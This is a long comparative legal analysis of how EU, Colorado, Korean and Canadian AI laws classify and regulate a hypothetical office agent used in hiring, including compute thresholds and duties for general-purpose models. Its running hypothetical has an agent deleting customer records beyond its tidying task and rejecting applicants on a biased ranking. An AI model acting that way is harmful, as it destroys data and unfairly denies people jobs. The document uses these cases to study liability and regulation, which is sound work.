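### An agent that deletes records

If the firm tells the office agent to tidy a shared drive and the agent deletes the customer records, neither statute covers the deletion, because nobody has made a decision about a person.

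The case is closer if the deleted files include 30 job applications that the recruiter has not yet read. Those applicants lose their chance of the job as surely as the people the agent ranked last. A lawyer could argue that the agent influenced the decision by removing 30 candidates from it, because the 2026 definition of a consequential decision includes an "action" about a consumer, and "constraining" is one of the ways an output can affect the outcome. The argument would probably fail, because the statute also requires an output that is a factor "used in making" the decision, and nobody used the deletion to decide anything.

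Even if it succeeded, the statute's remedies would not fit the harm. The 30 applicants would receive a notice, an explanation and perhaps a human review, but their applications no longer exist to be reviewed. The statute does not require the firm to keep backups or to limit which files an agent can delete. The 2024 Act would not have required those precautions either, because the risk management it required covered only algorithmic discrimination.

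Colorado has a separate law for one kind of harm that involves no decision. The Chatbot Safety Act, which also takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires operators to have protocols for suicide and self-harm and to protect teenage users from simulated emotional dependence, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page. It covers the companion chatbots that a list of decisions misses. It would not help the firm with the deleted records, because its duties concern conversations with users. The August draft also treats AI systems that only a company's own staff can use as not accessible to the general public.

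## Korea: listed sectors, serious effects and official confirmation

South Korea's science ministry gives human involvement more weight than Europe or Colorado does. Its guidelines cover hiring systems only where the hiring is fully automated, a limit the Act itself does not contain. The guidelines also seem to leave employers who use such systems unregulated. In Europe, the office agent stays in the high-risk category even if a recruiter approves every rejection. In Colorado, a recruiter who independently reviews the applications gives the firm a way to rebut a presumption.

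### A listed area and a serious effect

Under Article 2(4) of the AI Basic Act, a system is high-impact only if it is used in one of the listed areas, which include employment assessments, and has "the potential to significantly impact human life, safety, or fundamental rights", in CSET's translation. A program that sorts job applications into folders by date is used in a listed area but probably lacks that potential. A Korean company has to judge how serious the program's effects could be. In the EU, the provider would instead have to show that the program fits one of the four grounds for the minor-task exemption.

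Under the ministry's draft guidelines from autumn 2025, companies were to weigh how essential the affected rights are and how much the AI raises the risk to them, according to *AI Basic Act Guideline Commentary Series (3)* (2025), a newsletter from the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee. They were also to consider the system's purpose, functions and context, including its benefits and how acceptable society finds it. Under the EU's four grounds, a provider cannot offset a risk against a benefit in this way.

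The Korean definition refers to the areas in which people use a system, whereas the EU's list refers to the use its provider intends. Read literally, the Korean definition could cover the office agent as soon as the recruiter connects it to the applications, whatever the vendor's sales material contains. The agent's autonomy does not exclude it, because the Ministry of Science and ICT's guideline on the duties attached to high-impact AI (*고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인*) counts decisions that a system makes and carries out independently among the outputs of an AI system.

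### Review before launch

Article 33 requires an "AI business operator", the Act's term for the companies it regulates, to review in advance whether its AI is high-impact. An operator in doubt may ask the science minister to confirm the classification, and the minister may consult a specialist committee. The Ministry of Science and ICT treats confirmation as optional, so a company that considers its system high-impact can start complying without it.

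The Enforcement Decree, the regulation that fills in the Act's details, sets the criteria for confirmation. According to Lee (2026), in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, the September 2025 draft would have the ministry consider how widely people use a system, how severe and frequent the risks to fundamental rights are, and the characteristics of the area of use. Writing for the Stimson Center in July 2026, Lee still found the definition of high-impact AI unclear.

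These criteria are hard to apply to the office agent. Its vendor doesn't know how many customers will use it for hiring, so it can't estimate how widely or how often the agent will affect job applicants. The vendor could probably estimate the severity, since an unfair rejection denies someone a job wherever it happens.

Confirmation gives a company that is unsure about its system's status an official answer before launch, which the EU's self-assessment does not. But Korean companies have little financial reason to ask for it. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, the ministry can order a company to correct a breach of its high-impact duties and fine it up to 30 million won (about $20,000) if it ignores the order. The ministry can also impose the same fine on a company that fails to tell users in advance that a product relies on high-impact AI. DLA Piper lists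 no separate penalty for a careless review, and the grace period rules out most fines for now.

### Full automation as the dividing line

The guideline on determining high-impact AI is much narrower than the Act's list suggests. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026), a law review article, says the guideline covers fully automated hiring, fully automated electricity and water supply, and eligibility decisions in certain fully automated public services. The article describes the version of 22 January 2026. The Ministry of Science and ICT adopted a revised version a week later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT adopted guideline on standards and examples* (2026).

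Human involvement matters more in some areas than in others. In Park's summary, the guideline covers certain loan reviews that AI "significantly affects", as well as school tests and student records, with no mention of full automation. But Park concludes that the guideline largely excludes uses in which a person makes the final decision about someone's rights. The ministry has said that few current uses qualify, apart from self-driving cars at Level 4 or above, which need no human driver in the conditions they are designed for.

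The Korean approach sensibly aims to keep duties designed for decision-making systems from applying to tools that only advise people. This works if the recruiter reads the applications. If the recruiter glances at a ranking and approves 180 rejections, the applicants are hardly better off than under full automation, but the vendor may escape every high-impact duty.

In Korea, a vendor could avoid having to manage risks, explain results and keep records just by leaving the final decision to its customer's recruiters. The European Commission's draft would prevent this, because human involvement does not determine a system's classification under it.

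The worked example in the ministry's duties guideline shows how this line could make a product's high-impact status depend on whether customers follow its user guide. The fictional product, AI-Career, reads CVs, conducts video interviews and automatically decides who gets the job. Yet its user guide forbids customers from using its output as the sole ground for rejecting someone. A customer that obeyed would need another basis for each rejection, presumably a person's judgment, so the hiring would no longer be fully automated.

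The ministry's interpretation also has little basis in the text of Article 2(4), which covers "judgments or evaluations" and does not mention automation. A score that a recruiter consults is an evaluation even if the recruiter makes the decision. The guidelines do not bind courts, so a vendor that relies on human involvement to avoid the category takes some legal risk.

### Operators and users

The Act divides operators into developers, which develop and provide AI, and service businesses, which use a developer's AI to provide AI products or services. Shin & Kim's *인공지능 기본법과 콘텐츠 산업* (2026), a law firm newsletter, gives OpenAI and the Korean company Naver as examples of developers. Its example of a service business is Wrtn, which offers a writing service built on AI models. Someone who makes a video with OpenAI's Sora is only a user, because they receive an AI service without providing one.

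An employer that hires with AI could plausibly be a service business or a user. Park reports that the ministry's guideline treats it as a user, and compares the result with EU law:

| Party | EU AI Act | Korea, under the ministry's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Company that develops a hiring product | Provider | Developer and service business |
| Company that resells it unchanged | Distributor | Service business |
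| Employer that hires with it | Deployer | User |
| Job applicant | Affected person | Affected person |

The guideline also excludes companies that use AI internally to develop products or services their own business needs, and companies that only supply the results of using AI. On this reading, an employer that uses AI to screen its own applicants is a user without high-impact duties, whether it uses a general-purpose assistant or buys a dedicated hiring product.

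However, the ministry's documents are not entirely consistent. In its guideline on duties, the Ministry of Science and ICT responds to a company that bought a system and "merely operates" it. It says that service businesses must also plan for operational risks, though they can adopt the developer's plan if they have not significantly changed the system. This could be consistent with the other guideline if the company operates the system for its own customers. But the AI-Career example also describes a survey of the product's corporate customers as a survey of service businesses, which suggests that employers do have duties.

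Park argues that a court could reach that result too, because the statutory phrase about providing services "by use of" a developer's AI fits deployers better than developers or resellers. But the other half of the definition supports the opposite result, because an employer that screens its own applicants does not obviously provide an AI service to anyone. The ministry's reading is the safer prediction for now.

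The roles also determine whom the law protects. Most high-impact duties protect users, so the vendor must inform and protect the recruiter's firm. Under the decree, the vendor can give the required notice in its terms of service, which applicants will never see. Park thinks this makes little sense, because an employer can protect itself by contract, while the AI also affects applicants, who have no contract.

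Applicants have some protection. Article 3 gives affected people a right to ask for an explanation where this is technically and reasonably feasible, although DLA Piper does not list a refusal among the violations that can lead to an investigation or fine. Service businesses must also try to assess a high-impact system's effects on people's fundamental rights, but the ministry cannot penalise them for failing to do so. In the AI-Career example, applicants can object to a result and have someone review it, but the example is only guidance, so they could not easily enforce it.

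### What the developer owes

If the office agent is high-impact, its vendor has duties of its own, even if another company made the underlying language model. Under the Ministry of Science and ICT's duties guideline, a company that builds a general-purpose model into a high-impact system and provides that system counts as the system's developer. The vendor would have to publish the main points of its plans for managing risk, explaining results and protecting users, along with the name and contact details of whoever oversees the agent. It would also have to keep records of its compliance for five years.

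The model maker's position is less clear, because Park notes that the guidelines do not settle whether general-purpose models are outside the high-impact rules. At a minimum, Article 27 of the decree lets a service business ask a developer for the material it needs to comply, and the developer must try to cooperate. The vendor could probably use this provision, because a company can be both a developer and a service business. But a duty to try to cooperate is weaker than the written agreement that the EU requires between providers and their suppliers.

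Park also objects that developers now have duties they cannot easily perform, such as monitoring a system in real time after release and collecting feedback from users. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download may not know who its users are. The office agent's vendor can perform these duties more easily if the agent runs on its servers, but it still has no contact with the 200 applicants.

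### Criticism from both sides

*통합적 접근의 명암* (Kim and Omar, 2025), a report for the think tank ITIF, argues that the Act defines AI too broadly and that designating systems as high-impact is likely to add more paperwork than real accountability. CCIA (2025), a technology industry group, objected that the term "AI business operator" is too broad and inconsistently applied, and asked for separate duties for developers and deployers. In a December 2025 survey cited by Lee, 98% of 101 Korean AI start-ups did not feel ready to comply.

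Others think the ministry has weakened the law too much. In *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, a commentary for the privacy association IAPP on the September 2025 draft decree, Min called its regulatory functions "largely symbolic". Min argued that the fines are small, the ministry chose not to add any high-impact areas, and businesses can rely on measures their developer has already taken. The last point is only partly true. Under the final decree, a business that has not significantly changed a system can rely on its supplier's measures for risk management, explanations and user protection, but not for human oversight or record-keeping.

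Both complaints are partly justified, because the statute is broad and the guidelines narrow it. When the bill reached the National Assembly's legislation committee in December 2024, the chairman suggested passing it and amending any unfinished parts later. The ministry instead used the decree and guidelines to limit the law's effect on ordinary businesses. Park argues that this turned a law meant to protect affected people into something closer to telecoms regulation, which protects customers from their service provider. But a company can't fully rely on the guidelines' narrower reading, since a court may follow the statute's wording instead.

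In its AI action plan, the government asks the ministry to explicitly exclude general-purpose models from the high-impact category, divide duties more clearly between developers, distributors and deployers, and protect affected people instead of users. These changes would address some of the problems above. Park, who sits on the presidential council behind the plan and helped shape these proposals, also wants developers' duties to depend on the intended purpose of their systems. That would spare model makers those duties, but Korea, like the EU, would then have to decide the intended purpose of an agent built for any office task.

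The decree has changed once since January, to implement an earlier set of amendments. According to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), the draft added job seekers to the groups the law treats as vulnerable in relation to AI. The stated reason was their limited access to expensive AI services, but the change could still affect hiring, because an assessment of a high-impact system's effects on fundamental rights must consider vulnerable groups.

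### The recruiting agent in Korea

The table compares the likely Korean result, based on the ministry's guidelines as Park describes them, with the result under the European Commission's draft.

| Situation | Korea | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor sells the agent for hiring, and it ranks and rejects applicants alone | High-impact; the vendor has the duties and the employer is a user | High-risk; both have duties |
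| Same agent, but a recruiter makes every final decision | Probably not high-impact | High-risk |
| Vendor sells it for "any office task", and a recruiter lets it reject applicants alone | Unclear; the employer is probably a user | High-risk, because the vendor excludes no listed use |
| Employer builds its own agent to screen its own applicants | Employer probably has no high-impact duties | High-risk; the employer is provider and deployer |

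In the third case, Korea's focus on actual use should be an advantage, because the agent is rejecting applicants without human involvement. But the vendor reviewed the agent before launch, when no one was using it to reject applicants, and the recruiter's firm probably has no duty to do a review. The vendor could ask the ministry for confirmation, but it would have to describe the agent's uses and might not think to mention hiring.

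Even the first case could be disputed if the agent rejects 180 applicants and the recruiter interviews the other 20. The process was fully automated for the 180, but the vendor could argue that a person chose whom to hire. A court applying Article 2(4) directly would have less difficulty, because the agent evaluated all 200 applicants regardless of who made the final choice.

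## Separate duties for general-purpose models and systems

The office agent's vendor licensed its language model from another company, and the classifications described so far barely affect that company. A developer can train a model without intending any particular use for it, and thousands of vendors can then build it into products. The EU and Korea therefore each have a second set of rules that apply to certain AI models regardless of how they are used. Canada's government proposed similar rules for general-purpose systems in 2023, but Colorado has no equivalent.

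### From foundation models to Chapter V

The European Parliament adopted its negotiating position on the AI Act in June 2023, six months after the Council adopted its own. The Council wanted to extend the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems, but Parliament wrote a separate article for "foundation models". These are models trained on broad data at scale and adaptable to many tasks. Every provider of such a model would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. These duties would have applied regardless of the model's size or the provider's intended purpose.

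In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and suggested codes of conduct instead. The compromise reached that December kept binding rules but split the models into two tiers. All providers have to document their models, but only providers of upper-tier models have to assess and reduce risks. These rules became Chapter V of the Act, which uses the term "general-purpose AI model" instead of "foundation model". The chapter has applied to newly released models since 2 August 2025.

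The compromise matters for people like the 200 applicants. Parliament's text would have required the developer of almost any large language model to consider whether the model might discriminate, but Chapter V lets a developer in the lower tier release a model without assessing that risk.

### The two tiers

Providers in the lower tier have four main duties. They must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. The first two duties do not apply to models released under a free and open-source licence, unless those models are in the upper tier. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models treat training with 10²³ operations as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose, if it can also generate language, images or video.

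The information duty is the useful one for the office agent's vendor. It requires the model's developer to explain the model's capabilities and limitations well enough for the vendor to meet its own obligations. But the developer does not have to test how well the model ranks job applicants, so the vendor may receive accurate documentation that does not cover that use.

The upper tier covers models with systemic risk. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most advanced capabilities that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale through the products built on a model. The impact can come from a model's reach or from its effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. Providers in this tier must evaluate their models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents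 and protect the models against theft and attack.

A model can enter the upper tier in two ways. The Act presumes that a model has the necessary capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. It can also argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

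A common way to estimate training computation is to multiply six by the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) and by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, this gives 6 × 10²⁴ operations, below the EU threshold. Doubling the text to 20 trillion tokens gives 1.2 × 10²⁵, above the threshold. The same model would need about 167 trillion tokens to reach Korea's threshold of 10²⁶. The formula covers only the main training run, and later stages can add a great deal of computation.

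### How autonomy and tools count

Annex XIII lists what the European Commission should consider when designating a model, including its computation, size, performance on tests and number of users. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market if it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The list also includes the model's level of autonomy and the tools it can access, and the Commission advises that these factors "can be decisive".

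This is one of the few places where the Act gives weight to features that distinguish agents from other software. The Commission could, for example, treat the ability to send emails as a reason to put the underlying model in the upper tier. Tools are awkward to assess at the model level, though, because the vendor often connects them. A model that has no tools in one product may have full control of a mailbox in another.

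The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives upper-tier providers more detailed commitments. In its help-desk entry on agents, the European Commission points to several passages that apply to agentic use:

- Developers must consider whether a model's ability to operate autonomously and to plan over long periods could create systemic risk.
- They must also consider its access to tools, the level of human oversight and its interactions with other AI systems.
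- They must test the model with supporting software and tools similar to those it is likely to have in use.
- Their safety measures can include ways to identify agents, protocols for communication between agents, and tools for monitoring incidents.

The testing commitment is probably the most useful of these. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat window may behave differently when it has a browser, a mailbox and 50 steps to finish a task. Under the Code, a developer that expects customers to build agents cannot rely only on testing the model in a chat window.

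However, the Code mainly covers very large harms. It names four risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but have more discretion over what they find. An agent that deletes one firm's customer records or unfairly rejects 180 applicants is unlikely to count as a systemic risk.

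The Code is also voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. According to the preamble to the July 2026 amendments by the European Parliament and Council, such codes have limited legal effect and do not create a presumption that a signatory complies with the Act. But a provider can demonstrate compliance by relying on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must show in some other way that it meets them.

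### Who supervises the office agent

The Commission has exclusive power to supervise general-purpose models, which it exercises through the AI Office. The July 2026 amendments, adopted by the European Parliament and Council, also give the AI Office exclusive power over AI systems built on those models when the same provider developed both the model and the system, or when the two providers belong to the same corporate group. This power also covers AI systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines, whoever made the model.

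National authorities still supervise some systems even when one company made both the model and the system. These exceptions cover AI related to the regulated products in Annex I, safety components in critical infrastructure, systems for the administration of justice, and certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions. They do not include hiring or education.

The office agent's supervisor therefore depends on who made its model:

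| Arrangement | Model | Agent | Recruiter's firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor licenses the model from an unrelated developer | AI Office | National authority | National authority |
| Model developer sells its own office agent | AI Office | AI Office | National authority |
| Vendor and model developer belong to the same group | AI Office | AI Office | National authority |
| Recruiter's firm belongs to the group that made the model and the agent | AI Office | AI Office | AI Office |

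The second arrangement makes sense for the chat assistants and agents that big AI companies sell under their own names. One authority can examine both the model and the product, so a company cannot tell one regulator that a problem lies in the model and another that it lies in the interface. The AI Office can also inspect premises, accept binding commitments and impose fines, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026).

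But this arrangement makes different authorities responsible for the agent and the workplace where it is used. Suppose a rejected applicant complains to a national authority about an agent sold by the model's developer. The authority can investigate the employer, but it has to ask the AI Office to act against the developer and give well-founded reasons for its suspicion. The AI Office has up to four months to reply that it will use its powers or explain why it won't, and the job will probably have been filled long before then.

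The split also doesn't change any system's classification. If the developer has consistently excluded hiring from its agent's intended purpose, the AI Office cannot apply the high-risk requirements to the agent merely because it supervises the agent. It can still enforce the Act's bans, its transparency rules, and the developer's duties under Chapter V.

### Korea's threshold and its extra conditions

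Article 32 of Korea's AI Basic Act creates a category that lawyers call large-scale or high-performance AI. It is separate from high-impact AI, but Lee points out that one system can fall into both and face both sets of duties. According to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), AI falls under Article 32 if it meets three conditions:

1. Its training used at least 10²⁶ operations in total.
2. It applies cutting-edge AI technology.
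3. It is likely to have widespread and significant effects on people's fundamental rights.

Companies that provide such AI must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout its life cycle, set up a risk management system, and send the results to the science minister.

Passing the EU's computation threshold of 10²⁵ operations creates a presumption that the provider has to rebut. In Korea, passing 10²⁶ is only the first condition, and the Act has no way to cover a model below that threshold. The Asia Business Daily reports that the Korean government took the figure from a US national security memorandum.

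South Korean officials described the safety duties as a world first when the law took effect in January 2026, although the EU's duties for models with systemic risk had applied since August 2025. The government believed at the time that no model in Korea or abroad met the criteria, according to Jie's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (2026). It expected models that met them to appear soon.

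A draft notice from the Ministry of Science and ICT would set more detailed rules. It would count all training-related computation, including data preparation and fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model), but companies could exclude computation that did not materially improve performance. Companies would also have to report a safety incident within 24 hours of learning about it, describe their initial response within seven days of that report, and submit results within 15 days of it.

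The duties would apply to a model's developer and to any company that brings AI into the category by substantially changing it. In comments from August 2026, the software trade group BSA objected that the draft defines neither a substantial change nor a material contribution to performance. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations, and the office agent's vendor then fine-tunes it with another 2 × 10²⁴, for a total of 1.01 × 10²⁶. If the change counts as substantial and the model meets the other two conditions, the vendor takes on every duty under Article 32 and the developer has none, although the developer did 98% of the training and alone knows much about it.

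BSA's objection is a good one. The Commission's guidelines avoid the problem in Europe by treating a company that modifies someone else's model as a model provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computation used to train the original model. The company's duties then cover only the modification.

BSA also complains that neither the Act nor the draft makes clear whether the Korean duties apply to models or systems. The threshold for training computation suggests models, because training produces the model and not the mailbox connection or the user interface. The third condition suggests systems, because an effect on people's rights depends largely on what a product does. A ministry study group that began work in March 2026 is expected to consider this question and whether computation is still the right measure.

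### Most recent Claude models are below 10²⁶

An announcement from Anthropic in December 2026 makes that review more urgent. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has first-hand knowledge of this kind of information, which AI companies normally keep secret.

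The figure includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post that cites a clarification from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. Korea therefore could not bring these models into the category just by counting fine-tuning. It is less clear whether Anthropic counted computation for data preparation, which the Korean draft includes, so a model slightly below the threshold on Anthropic's count might be above it on Korea's. This difference would not bring in models far below the threshold, and Anthropic described many of its models as having used considerably less computation. A commenter replying to the post infers that the largest Claude models may still exceed 10²⁶, which is consistent with the word "most".

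The table shows how the two laws would treat three hypothetical models, all of them highly capable.

| Training computation | EU | Korea |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁴ | Lower tier, unless the Commission designates it | Outside Article 32 |
| 5 × 10²⁵ | Presumed to have systemic risk | Outside Article 32 |
| 2 × 10²⁶ | Presumed to have systemic risk | Covered if it also meets the other two conditions |

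If the office agent ran on a Claude model of the middle kind, the model's developer would have the full upper-tier duties in Europe and none under Korea's Article 32, even though the agent would be equally able to misuse a mailbox in either place.

IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish drew a similar conclusion about regulation generally, warning that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs alone could miss capable models because many recent gains came from better algorithms. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers since June. It believes its training is more efficient than its competitors', so the lower threshold could cover more of its models than theirs. This makes the recommendation more credible than companies' usual advice on regulatory thresholds.

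A lower threshold would still be a temporary solution. If developers learn to build an equally capable model with half the computation, a model that once needed 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations would need 7.5 × 10²⁴ and fall below the EU's threshold as well. The EU can respond by designating the model or by changing the threshold through a delegated act. Korea's government could lower the threshold in its Enforcement Decree but could not designate a particular model.

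Capability is hard to measure directly. Kaplan's post discusses pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. This loss does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A limit based on loss alone would therefore not cover much of what makes a model useful as an agent.

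Korean legislators have proposed other changes. 안 (2026) reports in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* that one bill from August 2026 would let the state designate models that pose serious risks to national security or public safety. A bill from June would require companies to set the scope of an AI agent's permissions in advance and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems. The June bill is more relevant to the office agent, because the agent's permission to send emails matters more to the applicants than the size of its training run. Neither bill had become law as of August. In November, ZDNet Korea's *어디까지 고영향 AI인가* (2026) reported criticism that the Act lacks adequate procedures for assigning responsibility and compensating victims when an AI system's action causes an accident.

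### Canada's general-purpose systems

Canada arrived at separate duties in a different way. The June 2022 version of AIDA, which came five months before ChatGPT, left the high-impact category to be defined in later regulations, so significant duties would have applied to a chat assistant only if those regulations covered it.

Both industry and civil society found the bill too vague, according to The Logic's *Champagne seeks to bring generative tools, social media algorithms into proposed AI*. The government responded in March 2023 with a companion document that explained the bill but did not change it. Regulators would consider the severity of possible harms, the scale of use, whether people could realistically opt out, and imbalances of power between a system's users and the people it affects. The document gave job-screening systems as an example of those that could be high-impact.

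In September 2023 Champagne, the industry minister, promised amendments but did not produce the text. On 28 September, opposition members halted a hearing of the House of Commons industry committee just after the privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, had finished his opening remarks. They passed a motion demanding the amendments, according to Tech Newsday's *Champagne squeezed to produce proposed amendments on privacy, AI bills* (2023). The demand was reasonable, since witnesses could hardly give useful evidence on a bill that the government had already decided to rewrite.

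Champagne outlined the changes in an October letter and sent the full text on 28 November. His second letter (Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry, 2023) listed five areas of amendment, including duties for general-purpose systems and the new schedule of high-impact uses. The amendments defined a general-purpose system as one designed to be used or adapted for many fields and purposes, including purposes its developers had not considered.

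The Canadian government left general-purpose systems off the high-impact list because stakeholders had argued that these systems were distinct and needed their own rules, according to Mondaq's *Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry of Canada releases proposed amendments*. Developers would have had to assess and reduce risks before launch. Gowling WLG's *Details on proposed amendments Canada's Bill C-27* describes further duties that would have applied to those who put general-purpose systems on the market and those who managed their operation. The government also wanted Canadians to be able to identify AI-generated content.

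AIDA would have covered the office agent more directly than the EU or Korean rules do. Chapter V applies to the company that trained the language model, while the Canadian duties would have applied to the vendor's finished product, regardless of how much computation was used in training or how the vendor advertised the agent. A vendor assessing the risks of an agent for any office task would have had to consider hiring, because it is a foreseeable use. A disclaimer would not have removed the agent from the category.

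The drawback of this approach is its breadth. The definition had no minimum size, so it could have included a start-up's small writing assistant as well as ChatGPT. The vendor would also have had little guidance on when it had assessed enough uses. But a duty to assess risks is easier to satisfy than the full high-risk requirements, because the vendor does not have to treat every foreseeable use as the product's purpose.

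Sookman (2023), in *Government proposals to amend AIDA*, argued after the October letter that the government still had not explained how much risk would make a system high-impact, and called its initial list vague and open-ended. The separate duties for general-purpose systems would have made that uncertainty less important but would not have resolved it, because the recruiter's firm would still have needed to know whether its own use of the agent was high-impact.

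Champagne warned the committee that delay could leave AI systems "unregulated in Canada for many more years", as quoted in Fasken's *Bill C-27 federal government releases amendments to Canada's proposed AI law* (2023). He exaggerated, because privacy and human rights laws also apply to AI, but he was right about the delay. The committee began voting on Bill C-27 in 2024 and was still working on its privacy provisions when the bill died the following January.

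Canada still has a voluntary code for advanced generative AI, which Champagne launched in September 2023 as a stopgap until AIDA could take effect. Signatories promise to assess risks, test their systems and publish information about them. Evan Solomon, who became the country's first minister for AI in May 2025, said the next month that the government would emphasize the economic benefits of AI more and regulation less. An employer in Toronto that uses a general-purpose agent to reject job applicants has to comply with human rights law, but no federal AI statute requires the agent's vendor to have considered that use.

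### A biased ranking in one firm

Suppose the language model inside the office agent gives lower scores to applicants with career gaps. Of the recruiter's 200 applications, 12 come from people who took time off to raise children, and the agent rejects all 12.

The model's developer is in the best position to fix this. If it finds the pattern in testing and retrains the model, every product built on the model improves, including agents whose vendors have excluded hiring as a use and agents that no authority knows about. Neither the vendor nor the recruiter's firm can do that. This is the best argument for rules that apply to the model itself, and it does not depend on predicting which firm will use the agent for hiring.

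But the current rules do not clearly require the developer to look for the pattern. In Europe, a lower-tier developer has no duty to assess it. An upper-tier developer must assess systemic risks, and 12 rejections at one firm are not systemic. A regulator could argue that the same bias in thousands of firms is systemic, because it affects fundamental rights and spreads through many products. That argument seems sound, but the Code does not list discrimination among the four risks that developers must always assess. In Korea, the developer could have this duty only if the model meets all three conditions in Article 32.

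The case is different if the bias comes from the workplace. The recruiter may have told the agent to prefer "candidates with continuous experience", and the model then ranked the applicants as instructed. A developer could train its model to question such an instruction, but the developer would not know the vacancy, the firm's other criteria or what the local law allows. Testing the model more thoroughly before release would not reveal what instructions a particular recruiter would give.

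Incident reports could in principle connect the two levels. The EU Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and Korea's draft notice defines risk partly in terms of such rights. BSA points out that these rights include equality and free choice of occupation under Korea's constitution, so an unfair rejection could fall within the draft's wording. It wants the ministry to limit reports to harms such as death, serious injury and major property damage, which would exclude the case of the 12 applicants.

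Even under the broad wording, BSA notes, developers may not know about an incident unless the company using the AI reports it to them. Here the recruiter sees only a plausible ranking, and each of the 12 applicants sees only one rejection. Comparing all 200 scores with the applicants' careers would reveal the pattern, but the developer doesn't have the scores, and its duties under Chapter V and Article 32 don't require the recruiter's firm to make the comparison.

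## When a system becomes high-risk after release

An employer that buys a high-risk AI system usually expects to be its deployer, whose main duties are to follow the instructions, supervise the system and report problems. Article 25 of the EU Act can make the employer the provider, which has to assess, document and register the system before anyone uses it. This can happen even if the employer writes no code, and with the office agent, one request from a recruiter may be enough.

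### Three ways to become the provider

Under Article 25(1), in the consolidated text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* page, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does one of three things:

1. It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service.
2. It makes a substantial modification to such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
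3. It changes the intended purpose of a system, including a general-purpose one, that was not classified as high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

The rebranding rule covers, for instance, a staffing agency that buys a CV-ranking product and sells it under its own brand. It may also cover the many employers that put their own name and logo on an in-house assistant, because the text does not require resale. If the office agent is high-risk because its vendor never ruled out its use in hiring, as paragraph 12 of the Commission's draft guidelines implies, an employer that relabels it might become the provider. Rebranding is the only one of the three cases in which the Act lets a contract allocate the provider's duties differently, so a careful buyer would have the vendor keep them by contract.

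A company that becomes a provider under Article 25 takes on all of a provider's duties for the system. According to *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, a company that modifies a general-purpose model has duties only for the change, such as documenting the new data it used.

### Whether one instruction changes the purpose

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the think tank CERRE, compares two companies that license the same chat assistant, which its provider did not release as a high-risk system. One company builds a recruiting tool that sends the assistant a job description and CVs with a prepared prompt, and returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. That company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, although it has not changed the assistant itself. The other company gives the assistant to all its staff. Its HR employees still screen applicants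 by hand, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some ask it to compare candidates' skills and degrees. CERRE finds it unclear whether this makes the second company a provider. It warns that a low threshold could turn many deployers into providers, perhaps including universities whose teachers draft exam questions with an assistant.

The recruiter with 200 applications falls somewhere between these companies, having built no tool but let the agent make and send the decisions.

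The firm has a good argument that the intended purpose never changed. The provider's documents determine that purpose, and a recruiter's request doesn't change them. On this view, the recruiter misused an office agent that was never high-risk, so nobody has high-risk duties, not even the lighter ones that apply to deployers.

But Article 25(1) names deployers among those who can change a system's purpose. Deployers rarely publish manuals or sales material, so they can change a purpose mainly by deciding what to use the system for. This argument gets stronger the more firmly a company settles on the new use. A recruiter who once asks the agent to compare two CVs has probably only misused it. A recruiter who connects the agent to the applications mailbox and has it reject 180 people has given it a role in the firm's hiring process, even if it took only a single instruction.

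In *Boiling the Frog*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2026) reach a different answer for an employee who uses a general-purpose agent to filter job applications. They argue that the agent's intended purpose includes every use its provider has not consistently forbidden, so the provider has the high-risk duties even though the employee started the high-risk use. Four of them also worked on *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini and colleagues), which similarly advises companies that sell general-purpose agent platforms either to exclude the listed uses by both contract and technical means, or to design for the strictest rules that a foreseeable use would trigger.

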